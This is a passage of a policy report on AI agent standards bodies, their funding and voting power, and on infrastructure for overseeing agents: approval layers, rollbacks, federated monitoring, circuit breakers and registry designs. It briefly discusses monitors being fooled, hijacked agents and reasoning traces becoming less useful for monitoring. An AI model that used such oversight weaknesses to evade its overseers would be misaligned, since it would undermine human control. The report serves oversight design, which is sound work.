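Network effects may therefore weaken for message formats but remain strong for registries, certificate issuers and payment networks. A guesthouse could accept booking requests in twenty formats at little extra cost, but it would be much less willing to rely on twenty organisations to vouch for the agents making the bookings.

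## Who is setting agent standards

If a guesthouse will rely on only a few organisations to vouch for agents, it matters who runs those organisations and who writes their rules. Several bodies are working on agent standards, and they differ widely in who gets a vote.

| Body | Main work on agents | Who decides | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI Foundation | MCP and A2A | A board of member companies on money and new projects; each project's maintainers on technical changes | Member companies |
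| x402 Foundation | x402 | The same split | Member companies |
| FIDO Alliance | AP2 and Verifiable Intent | Member companies, in working groups | Member companies |
| IETF | OAuth, Web Bot Auth and WIMSE | Anyone who takes part, by "rough consensus" | Meeting fees, sponsors and the non-profit Internet Society |
| World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) | Browser standards and verifiable credentials | Member organisations | Member organisations |
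| OpenID Foundation | OpenID Connect and related login standards | Members | Members |
| NIST, the US standards agency | Guidance on identity and security | Government staff, after public comment | US taxpayers |
| ISO and the ITU | Formal international standards | National standards bodies at ISO; governments at the ITU, a UN agency | Their members |

### Seats and fees at the Agentic AI Foundation

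In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which it founded with OpenAI, Block (a payments company) and others, according to *AI Agent Protocol Wars*. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many shared software projects. By August 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation had grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

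Members of the Agentic AI Foundation that pay more get more influence. The foundation charges existing Linux Foundation members $350,000 a year for platinum membership, $200,000 for gold and between $5,000 and $75,000 for silver. Only eight companies can be platinum members. NinjaTech AI, another member, lists them as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each platinum member has a guaranteed board seat, gold members elect representatives to shared seats, and associate members have no vote.

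The platinum members also control which new projects are considered, through a technical committee that has one person from each of them. The committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Platinum members chair all seven working groups, including those on identity, commerce and security. The board's chair, David Nalley, works for Amazon Web Services (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

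Anyone can use MCP or A2A without paying, propose changes to the code and watch meetings of the Agentic AI Foundation's technical committee. But a start-up with a rival protocol would have to persuade eight large companies, some of which built the existing protocols, to let it in. So Melvin Carvalho, replying in Cornejo (2025), *Agentic AI Foundation*, a thread on a W3C mailing list, was about half right that the foundation looked like "a pay for access model". Even paying members have had trouble getting involved. In *A Stronger Voice*, a post on the foundation's own site, Pineda (2026) conceded that the route from wanting to contribute to contributing "stayed foggy".

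### The x402 Foundation's eighteen votes

Coinbase, Cloudflare and Stripe began forming a separate foundation for x402 in April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) described x402 at the time as one of at least two competing standards for payments between machines. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in July that the x402 Foundation was fully active, with 40 members (17 premier, 18 general and 5 associate).

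The Linux Foundation's *Directed Fund Participation Agreement* sets out the fees and voting rules:

| | Premier | General |
|---|---|---|
| Members in July 2026 | 17 | 18 |
| Annual fee | $200,000 | $25,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers |
| Votes on the board | 17 | 1 |
| Who picks the representatives | Each member picks its own | The board |

At these prices, premier members pay between 72% and 88% of the fees and hold 94% of the votes. Their votes also let them choose the general members' only representative, whom the board selects from the nominees. To nominate someone, a general member must have contributed to the technical project at least three times in the previous six months.

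The charter gives the board no say over x402's technical direction, so a company can't change the protocol by buying a board seat. But the board can set up a conformance programme to test whether products follow the standard. If shops came to insist on products that had passed, the tests could matter nearly as much as the specification.

### Does a donation make a protocol neutral?

Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) argues that the direct competitors among A2A's more than 150 partners would not stay together if one of them controlled the protocol.

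There is decent evidence for this. Microsoft, which competes with Google in cloud computing, welcomed A2A as "a neutral nonprofit project" in Google's announcement of the donation. Two months later, IBM merged its own agent protocol into A2A. IBM might have done so anyway, but handing its work to a project that Google owned would have been harder to justify. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, is also an encouraging precedent. Google donated it in 2015, and Amazon and Microsoft now sell services based on it.

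Donating a protocol does little to change who maintains it. When Anthropic donated MCP, the project kept its existing maintainers. Its rules let the lead maintainers veto the others' decisions, and one of the leads was David Soria Parra, an Anthropic engineer who had helped create the protocol. This arrangement is common in shared software projects and often works well, because somebody has to keep the design coherent. It also means that a company with ten engineers working full-time on a protocol will usually have more influence than one that pays for a seat but contributes no engineers.

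Default settings are even less likely to change, because many developers won't bother to choose something else. The Linux Foundation says that x402 supports payment methods from cards to stablecoins, but almost all x402 payments use the stablecoin USDC. Coinbase earns a share of the interest on USDC's reserves, and it also runs the largest facilitator and a public catalogue of sellers. Google's sample code for AP2 uses a Google model unless a developer changes it.

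I think donating a protocol to a foundation mostly protects companies against its original owner. Google, for example, would find it much harder to charge rivals for A2A or shut them out. Donation protects companies much less against a group of large members that want the same thing, such as light record-keeping requirements. The number of competitors on a members' list is a poor measure of that risk. A better test would be whether a foundation ever adopts a change that its largest members oppose and its smaller users want.

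### Card networks at the FIDO Alliance

The FIDO Alliance has two groups working on agents, one on authentication and one on payments. When the authentication group started in April, its chairs came from Google, OpenAI and the pharmacy and insurance company CVS Health, and its vice-chairs came from Amazon, Google and the login company Okta (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group, which is developing AP2 and Verifiable Intent into a common standard.

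Mastercard therefore helps to chair the group reviewing the company's own contribution. A chair normally guides discussion and can't approve a standard alone, and it would be odd to write a card-payment standard without the card networks. Liability is the more serious concern. AP2 lets the payment networks decide who bears a loss, so the companies leading the work on what a mandate must prove also write the rules on chargebacks. They have good reasons to want clear evidence, but a traveller whose assistant acted on a false claim might want the mandate to include what the assistant read, and none of the group's chairs represents customers like her.

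The same companies hold leading positions in several bodies:

| Company | Platinum seat at the Agentic AI Foundation | Premier seat at the x402 Foundation | Post in FIDO's agent groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Yes | Chair and vice-chair, authentication |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Vice-chair, authentication |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Chair, authentication |
| Cloudflare | Yes | Yes | None |
| Mastercard | No | Yes | Chair, payments |
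| Visa | No | Yes | Chair, payments |

This overlap can be useful, since people who sit on several committees notice when two of them are writing incompatible rules. It also means the same companies are often involved again when a dispute moves to another body.

### The bodies that anyone can join

The IETF has no members and holds no formal votes. Anyone can join a mailing list for free, and chairs judge whether a group has reached "rough consensus", which needn't be unanimous. This makes it much harder to buy influence directly. But taking part in several groups can be close to a full-time job, and most people who can spend that much time have an employer with an interest in the result.

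Flanagan (2026) writes in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* that the IETF and W3C overlap less than their many AI projects suggest. One IETF group is designing a way for publishers to state whether AI systems may use their content, for example for training. It leaves identifying bots by their signatures to another group, Web Bot Auth. Neither the publisher's statement nor the bot's signature forces the bot to follow the publisher's wishes.

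W3C is most important where agents use browsers. Its community groups are free to join, but their reports aren't official standards, and browser makers can add features without waiting for an official standard. WebMCP, for example, lets a web page offer its functions directly to an agent. Google included it in a test version of Chrome in February 2026, according to *AI Agent Protocol Wars*. The specification was still a community-group draft. If enough websites use a feature that is already in Chrome, W3C will find it hard to change.

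Work on permissions also involves duplication. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two independent proposals, both called AAuth. One, by Dick Hardt, who edited the original OAuth 2.0 standard, now feeds into work at the OpenID Foundation. The other, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. The foundation also has a community group on AI and identity. In comments to NIST in March, it described the group's participants as staff of technology companies, banks and security vendors, along with independent researchers (OpenID Foundation, 2026).

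### What the US government has done

In February 2026, NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three aims: industry-led standards with US leadership in international bodies, shared open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The US government therefore chose from the start to support companies' standards instead of writing its own.

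The same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. However, Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* explains that the project leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, though later versions may include them. The project would help a bank manage its own agents, but it wouldn't help an airline with the harder problem of deciding whether to trust a traveller's agent.

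NIST has since issued several documents:

- In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* drew on the comments to warn companies against familiar mistakes, such as giving agents a person's password or a key that never expires. It called consumers' agents the greater challenge and said FIDO's work on them was at an early stage.
- On 15 September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse.
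- In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for companies whose agents take significant actions that nobody instructed. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.
- On 27 October came Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in the series that began in August.

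None of this is binding. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) points out that NIST's frameworks still often influence what regulators expect and what large customers demand from suppliers. The government is also a large customer, and it hasn't solved the problem for its own agents. In August the intelligence official Doug Cossa said the government had no unified system for identifying agents across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

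ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) says that the NIST centre that launched the initiative has no permanent director, has stopped publishing its research and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. A different part of NIST runs the identity project, so that work may be less affected by these problems. But companies that want long-term guidance have reason to doubt that the wider initiative will provide it.

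### China, Europe and the international bodies

China's large technology companies have not built an entirely separate set of protocols for agents. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that Huawei uses A2A between Celia, its phone assistant, and agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to assistants from Huawei and other phone makers in the same way, so that users can ask an assistant to start a message or call. Huawei is a gold member of the foundation, which scheduled a developer meeting in Shanghai for September. But two companies are thin evidence about a whole country, and the foundation has an interest in presenting A2A as global.

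Chinese developers have also produced rival designs. One of them, the open-source Agent Network Protocol, gives each agent a decentralised identifier similar to those in KYA-OS. Its supporters helped set up a community group on agent protocols in 2025 at the W3C, an international standards body.

The US and China differ more sharply over who should set standards. US policy favours standards led by companies, while China has often preferred the ITU, whose members are governments. In 2019 Huawei and Chinese telephone companies proposed New IP, a new set of Internet protocols, at the ITU. Western governments and many Internet engineers objected that the work belonged at the IETF, and the proposal failed. A global agent registry could easily cause a similar dispute, because its operator could refuse or remove names.

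Countries may diverge further over official identity. China introduced a national online ID in July 2025, and EU law gives member states until the end of 2026 to offer their citizens a digital identity wallet. The United States has no national equivalent. Even if all agents used a common message format, a Portuguese guesthouse might soon be able to check that an agent is acting for a French traveller but have no comparable way to check for an American.

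In Europe, CEN and CENELEC are writing standards on subjects such as risk management and record-keeping, which companies can follow to show that a high-risk system complies with the AI Act. The standards are late, which is one reason the European Commission gave for postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. ISO has been working on a standard for AI system logs that could support the same law. These standards would cover a company's internal practices, whereas MCP, A2A and AP2 cover what passes between companies.

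### What developers use

*Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) found that the most heavily announced protocols often weren't the most used. It compared announcements with public data, as of 19 November, on software package downloads, changes to the code (commits) and stars, which are bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub. Developers have largely settled on MCP for connecting agents to tools and on A2A for communication between agents, but there is no clear winner among the many competing approaches to identity and delegation.

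Edwards runs two identity companies, Authrty and Cheqd, so he stands to benefit from an unsettled market for identity. But in his data, the most downloaded identity project is Web Bot Auth, which doesn't use the decentralised identifiers that his industry group promotes. He correctly adds that Web Bot Auth doesn't solve delegation.

Trent (2026) reached the same conclusion in September in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*. Brennenstuhl's *Agent authorization, on the record* maps 41 specifications related to agents' permissions, with 67 links between them. Some of these build on each other, so they aren't all rivals, but a developer still has many to choose from. Discovery was also unsettled as of April, according to Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* (2026). That group maintains one of the competing discovery protocols and is bidding to run a .agent domain.

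The numbers for MCP are large, but each measure is flawed. The newsletter Builder Radar reports 195.9 million downloads a month for one of MCP's software kits, more than for OpenAI's or Anthropic's own kits. Automated systems download the package again each time they rebuild a program, so the number of developers is far smaller. Stars take no effort to give, and commits measure work on a protocol rather than use of it. Together, these measures are convincing evidence that MCP is ahead, but they can't show how many agents use it to deal with strangers.

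A shared protocol can also leave a few services in a strong position. *MCP in Practice*, by Rosenblat, Strauss and colleagues, studied 2,874 MCP servers in 2025 and found that the ten most popular had 45.7% of all stars. Anyone can publish an MCP server, but agents may still depend on a few.

### Is Cloudflare becoming a gatekeeper?

Cloudflare handles so much of the web's traffic that its decisions about agents can matter more than a vote on any standards committee. One of its engineers, Meunier, co-wrote the main Web Bot Auth drafts with an engineer from Google. Cloudflare checks agents' signatures for its customers, keeps a list of recognised agents that operators can apply to join, and sells a gateway that charges agents for access. Critics object that an operator may follow every open standard and still need Cloudflare's approval to reach much of the web.

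Cloudflare replies that it is only one option. Galilee and colleagues say that website owners choose their own identity providers, payment processors and agent partners, and that Cloudflare's products have "no privileged path" through the system. They acknowledge that the company is in the middle "by design" but describe its role as neutral.

The reply is fair about the standards, since competitors such as Akamai and Amazon also check Web Bot Auth signatures, and a site can write its own software to do so. It is much weaker on defaults. A small hotel that uses Cloudflare to keep its website online will probably keep Cloudflare's default setting rather than choose which agents to admit, as will many thousands of other sites. An operator that Cloudflare turns away can't realistically persuade each of them to change the setting.

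Google showed with website certificates that this kind of power can do good. But Cloudflare would be judging its customers' visitors while earning money from charging them. Its claim to neutrality would be much easier to check if it published the criteria for its list and a record of refusals, and offered a quick way to appeal.

### Who is missing

Most seats on the bodies setting agent standards belong to companies that build agents, sell security or move money. CVS Health is the only company chairing either of FIDO's two groups that mainly serves the public in another line of business. The x402 Foundation's 40 members include card networks, blockchain organisations and cloud companies, but no airline, hotel group or consumer organisation.

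The Agentic AI Foundation has a broader membership. Its silver members include the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI. TechIntelPro's *Agentic AI Foundation expands to 190 member organizations* lists Consumer Reports and two universities among the newer members. But none of these organizations has a platinum seat, so none sits on the committee that reviews new projects.

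People harmed by agents have even less say, because they may never have chosen to use an agent. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's October practices leave them dangerously exposed. The practices do advise companies to coordinate with affected parties, but they are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train and test agents. The owner of a system that an agent breaks into can't use the practices to demand a warning.

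Cost also keeps small businesses out. A family guesthouse would pay $25,000 a year to join the x402 Foundation, plus $5,000 for the required Linux Foundation membership. That total is the price of more than 100 nights in its $290 room, and the guesthouse would get a share in one of eighteen votes. It could follow the IETF's mailing lists for free, but nobody there has time to read them.

The EU partly addresses this problem by helping to fund ANEC, an organisation that sends experts to speak for consumers while standards are still being drafted. The agent foundations could pay for something similar out of their membership fees. The x402 Foundation's premier members alone pay $3.4 million a year, and two full-time consumer experts at $150,000 each would cost less than a tenth of that.

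## How design choices help or hinder oversight

Oversight here means the ability of users, operators, affected people and public authorities to see what agents do, stop them and obtain redress. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the word more narrowly to mean tracking what agents do and working out what happened after an incident. That definition suits a laboratory that tests models, but it doesn't cover a guesthouse owner who wants to stop an agent from making false bookings and get her money back.

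These groups often want different things, so the same feature can improve one group's oversight and weaken another's. A traveller wants to undo a bad purchase, while the guesthouse wants the sale to be final. The police may want names that honest users would rather keep private.

### Limiting what agents can reach

Chan and colleagues' basic case for infrastructure is that an agent does harm through its dealings with others, so restricting those dealings restricts the harm. If a bank refuses requests from travel assistants, a hijacked travel assistant can't empty an account there. The bank enforces this limit, so it works even if someone has completely fooled the model.

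UK AISI found in December 2026 that the reasoning models write out as they work is becoming less useful for monitoring them, so limits and records outside the agent are also becoming more valuable.

An **agent channel** is a separate entrance to a service for agents. Hospitals similarly keep some medical data on separate networks, and home routers offer guest Wi-Fi. A hotel could build a separate software interface for agents on its own, but reserving a block of internet addresses for them would need much wider cooperation.

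A separate interface for AI agents gives an attacker fewer places to hide a prompt injection than a web page full of images and adverts, although ordinary text can still contain one. A hotel, for example, could also apply special rules on that interface, such as a free cancellation period for every booking an agent makes.

A separate channel for agents helps oversight only if agents use it. To encourage them, Chan and colleagues suggest allowing more requests through the agent channel than through the human website. They warned in 2025 that there might not be much time to get agents to adopt such a channel, because agents that can use human websites have less need for it. Much of that time has passed, since agents now complete nearly as many website tasks as people do. A hotel, for example, can still attract agents to its channel with faster answers, but closing the channel in an emergency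 won't stop agents that use the ordinary website.

### Approval before and rollback after

An **approval layer**, which Chan and colleagues call an oversight layer, flags questionable actions so that an overseer, such as the traveller, her manager or a trusted automated system, can reject or correct them. These decisions also create useful data. An insurer, for example, could charge more to cover an agent whose overseers often reject its actions.

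Human attention is the weak point. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which ten are harmful. The monitor catches nine of the ten but also flags 2% of the harmless actions:

- real warnings: 9
- false warnings: 0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 200

Only about one in 23 of the 209 warnings is real. Checking them all at 30 seconds each takes an hour and three quarters, and most people would start tapping "approve" without checking long before the end. It helps to ask for approval only when a mistake would be hard to undo.

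Companies may make approvals easy to skip or set default spending limits too high. Chan and colleagues point out that social media companies haven't let users see less of the sensational content that keeps them watching adverts.

A **rollback**, which reverses an action, is fairly simple when one company controls everything, since software can restore a database to a saved state. It is much harder across companies. If an assistant books a guesthouse room and then a taxi to it, and the guesthouse turns away another guest, undoing the booking means cancelling the taxi too, and the guesthouse still loses the guest it turned away. Rollbacks therefore work best soon after the action, before much else depends on it.

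Sellers may resist reversals because they can't plan if orders keep disappearing. The parties could address this by agreeing in advance on when a purchase can be reversed. Chan and colleagues give the example of two agents that agree to cancel a trade if an independent monitor finds that one tricked the other. Reversals also create a moral hazard, since users have less reason to supervise their agents if mistakes can be undone. Insurance could reduce this problem if, for example, the user had to pay the first $50 of every reversed purchase.

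### Patterns that no single company can see

Chan compares **federated monitoring**, in which companies pool anonymised data about agents, to the work of the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The United States created the council after the 2008 financial crisis to watch for risks across the financial system.

Pooling counts of suspicious orders can help companies notice a pattern that each would miss alone. Suppose each of five companies averages two suspicious agent orders an hour, at random and independently. One hour, each sees four. A single company would see four or more by chance in about one hour out of seven, so none has much reason to worry. Together they have 20 orders instead of the expected ten, and chance alone would produce that many in only about one hour out of 290. The companies can discover this without sharing any customers' names.

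No hosting company can monitor agents that people run on their own computers, so incident reports from other agents may be the only warning about them. But a dishonest agent can write thousands of convincing false reports, so someone has to filter the reports. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting, as in aviation, to make companies less afraid of embarrassment. Confidentiality would help companies learn from failures, but it would also make it harder for victims to find out who caused them.

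Even if competitors agree to pool their data, Chan warns, academics and independent researchers may not get it.

### Emergency limits

A **circuit breaker** automatically slows or stops activity when some measure passes a threshold. *Stock market circuit breakers*, an official page for US investors, explains the best-known version, which uses the S&P 500 share index:

| Fall in the index in one day | What happens |
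|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The two shorter halts don't apply from 3:25 p.m. Individual stocks have separate limits. If a stock's price stays at the edge of its permitted band for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes restricting agent activity when there are signs of trouble, such as a sudden increase in transactions between agents or one group of agents taking over an unusual share of some resource. The first response would be local, such as limiting how many requests the fastest agents can make. The last resort would be to pause all non-essential agent activity. Activity would fully resume only after someone had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

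A simulation in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) gives some evidence that such limits can work. It put hundreds of AI trading agents in a market and exposed them to a headline that could set off a crash. Having agents corroborate the news before they traded wasn't enough, because the market still crashed in 80% to 100% of runs when this safeguard missed a random quarter of 800 agents.

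Two rules outside the language model did much better. One quickly halted trading when the price moved unusually far, and the other stopped any agent that had lost 3% of a full position from trading. With both in place, no run crashed, even when the corroboration safeguard missed half of the agents. The loss limit didn't make agents sell, because many forced sales at once would have deepened the fall.

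A drawback of the fast rule was that it also halted agents in calm hours. With the threshold at three standard deviations, it halted a group of 400 agents running on DeepSeek's model an average of 0.6 times per calm hour. Raising the threshold to five cut this to 0.2. For agents running on Google's Gemini, the figures at the same thresholds were 2.4 and 1.5. Operators change models often, and a threshold that suits one model may be wrong for another.

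A circuit breaker is unusually easy to install in a stock market, because everyone can see the price and exchanges can stop trading. Agents that book hotels have no equivalent of either, and a surge in their requests might come from an attack or from a concert announcement. Someone would also have to decide which agents count as "non-essential". Pausing every shopping agent, for example, could stop one from reordering a patient's insulin.

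### What researchers want to work on next

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries agreed on a set of AI safety research priorities after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They came from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society. They found that work on agents had converged most on identity credentials, while work on detecting and repairing harm was less mature.

One agenda for groups of agents includes agent IDs, reputation systems, ways to monitor the companies that supply agents' computing power, and a search for the best places to intervene. It also calls for field observations of how agents behave together, since laboratory tests of one agent can miss failures that arise between several.

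A companion document on current practice says that people must be able to pause, redirect and stop an agent, and that the agent must not be able to tamper with the controls. It describes graded responses, from slowing an agent down to isolating it to shutting it down. The contributors disagreed about how to rank the research priorities. The guidance covers only agents that are compromised, misused or faulty, not those that work exactly as engineered but pursue the wrong goal.

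### How infrastructure can weaken oversight

Faster payments and automatic identity checks remove delays that used to give people a chance to notice mistakes. If a person needs 30 seconds to review an action, checking everything done by an agent that takes 1,000 actions a minute would require 500 reviewers. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) therefore proposes a first layer of automated overseers that would enforce basic rules and flag anomalies at machine speed.

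Automated oversight is probably unavoidable for agents this fast, but the overseer can be fooled too. If it runs on the same model as the agents, the same trick may work on both. Fixed rules, like the loss limits in the trading simulation, are harder to fool but can't detect new kinds of fraud. For important actions, it may be better to deliberately keep some of the old delay.

Valid signatures can also create false assurance. If a shop runs lighter fraud checks on signed agents, a hijacked agent from a well-known operator gets through more easily than an honest agent the shop doesn't recognize. The hijacked agent's mandate may be valid even though someone manipulated its choice. Certificates carry a similar risk. Chan and colleagues say a certificate should claim only what can be scientifically known about an agent, and that it may be difficult to put useful bounds on whether an agent will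 ever break a safety rule.

Another objection is that only honest operators will register, so a registry will contain detailed records of the operators who need the least oversight. This is a good argument against voluntary registration with no consequences for failing to register. It is weaker if services refuse unregistered agents or limit what they can do.

The number of services that must refuse unregistered agents depends on the kind of harm. Against ordinary fraud, partial adoption still protects the services that adopt. If six of ten shops refuse unregistered agents, a thief using one is limited to the other four. Partial adoption may do little against a chain reaction, in which the unprotected agents affect everyone else. In the trading simulation, the market was not protected even when three quarters of the agents corroborated the news.

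Central control makes it easier to find dissidents as well as fraudsters. In 2026, China's internet regulator called for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, capabilities and compliance certificates. This would help a shop deal with an unfamiliar agent, but it could also let officials block an unwelcome agent from every shop at once. Identifiers that link a person's visits add to the danger, and Chan and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity can discourage whistleblowers.

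Open blockchains can hinder oversight because if a program is built without a stop function, nobody can add one after it goes wrong. This protects agents run by thieves as much as those run by dissidents. But many supposedly open systems still depend on a company. For example, Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, can freeze the tokens in an account, although it can't reverse a payment.

### One fraud under three designs

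In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort systems of agents by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may govern all the agents, several may agree on common rules, or nobody may be in charge. They conclude that as shared governance weakens, controls move out of reach of the company that deploys the agent. Registries can follow roughly the same three patterns.

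Suppose a registered agent advertises holiday apartments that don't exist on ten booking services. On each service, it collects a $100 deposit every two minutes. In an hour it would take $30,000 from 300 people, but no service would see more than 30 bookings. Across all ten services it takes $500 a minute, so if they all stop it together, the loss is

*L* = $500 × (*d* + *p*)

where *d* is the number of minutes needed to spot the fraud and *p* is the number needed to get every service to act.

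If one company owns the registry, it sees the agent's activity on all ten services and spots the pattern after ten minutes. The services refresh the company's list of suspended agents every five minutes, so the fraud stops within 15 minutes and the loss is at most $7,500.

With **an open blockchain registry**, anyone can see the agent's entry but nobody can suspend it, so each service decides for itself whether to block the agent. Five block it after 30 minutes, and the other five don't react within the hour. The loss is $15,000 in the first half hour and $7,500 in the second, for a total of $22,500. If the agent returns under a new registration, the loss could be the full $30,000.

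In a federation with lawful access, several registries keep their own members' identities and send one another warnings. They take 20 minutes to match complaints from two services and ten more to suspend the agent everywhere, by which time losses have reached $15,000. The suspension ends after 24 hours unless an independent reviewer confirms it. The registry that knows the operator's name releases it only under a court order, much as internet providers can identify a customer for a criminal investigation.

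| | One company | Open blockchain | Federation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud stops after | 15 minutes | 30 minutes on five services, an hour or more on the rest | 30 minutes |
| Loss | $7,500 | $22,500 or more | $15,000 |
| Time to identify the operator | Hours, if the company checked its documents | Weeks if the money reached an exchange that knows its customer, otherwise perhaps never | Days or weeks, longer across borders |
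| Time to compensate victims | Days, if the company holds the money and agrees | Perhaps never, unless the agent left a deposit or someone freezes its funds | Weeks, if members must have insurance |

The times are invented, but the single company's advantage is realistic. It can see everything and doesn't have to ask anyone's permission.

That also makes a single company the most dangerous of the three if it abuses its power. Suppose it wants to harm an honest tour firm that earns $2,000 a day through its agent. The company could ban the agent from all ten services within five minutes and keep it out for a month, costing the firm $60,000. It could also read the agent's bookings and use them to help a competitor.

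In the federation, a wrongful suspension would end after a day and cost $2,000. This protection requires an independent reviewer. If a government controls the reviewer and the courts, or the largest registries collude, the federation could do as much damage as the single company. On the blockchain, nobody could remove the firm's agent, but a competitor could study its public payments indefinitely or post many fake bad ratings of it.

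On these figures, the federation loses $7,500 more than the single company in each fraud but $58,000 less in each wrongful ban. Its total losses are lower if there is more than about one wrongful ban for every eight frauds. The blockchain loses less than the federation only if there are nearly four wrongful bans for every fraud. Money is a poor measure of some abuses, such as cutting off a journalist, which strengthens the case for limits on the overseer.

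Nobody choosing a design knows how often an overseer will abuse its power. A company that behaves well today may have a different owner in five years. For agents that handle large sums or sensitive services, that uncertainty makes the federation the safest of the three designs, provided the courts work. For tiny purchases, the federation's reviewers and court orders would cost more than the frauds.

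A simple change to payments would help more than the choice of registry. If every booking service held the deposit until the customer checked in, all the victims could get their money back under any of the designs, and the services would need no new identity system. Holding the payment wouldn't work for a weather forecast, which the buyer uses at once, but many larger purchases leave time for it.

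### Choices that are hard to reverse

The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) is an Internet protocol that people regret but can't easily replace. Networks use it to tell one another where to send traffic, and under the original rules any network can claim a route to any other. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally brought it down worldwide. Chan and colleagues note that a version with verifiable routes has spread slowly because, here too, the first to switch gain little until others follow.

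Several choices about agents could become just as hard to undo:

| Choice | Why it is hard to reverse | A more flexible option |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing permanent IDs and ratings on a blockchain | Anyone may have kept a copy | Replaceable IDs, with personal details kept elsewhere |
| Making all payments final | Sellers come to rely on keeping the money | A waiting period for large payments |
| Running one worldwide registry | Software everywhere depends on its names and decisions | Several registries that let agents move |
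| Leaving the user's limits out of requests | Old software won't check a field that designers add later | A required field from the beginning |
| Giving authorities secret access | Outsiders can't tell who has used it | Access by court order, with a public count of orders |

Thresholds are much easier to change. The US Securities and Exchange Commission standardised stock-market circuit breakers after the 1987 crash. In 1998 it approved new limits that let shares fall further before trading stopped, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading*. Trading would normally halt for an hour if the Dow Jones index fell 10%, two hours if it fell 20%, and the rest of the day if it fell 30%. Today's limits use a different index, start at 7% and have much shorter halts. The exchanges could make these changes without replacing traders' systems.

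Designers of agent infrastructure can keep uncertain decisions easy to change by putting them in settings instead of message formats. For example, each service's operator can adjust its request limit after learning more. Expiry dates also help. If every agent credential lasts at most 90 days, a new rule for issuing credentials will apply to all of them within 90 days. Permanent credentials issued under the old rule can stay in use for as long as anyone accepts them.
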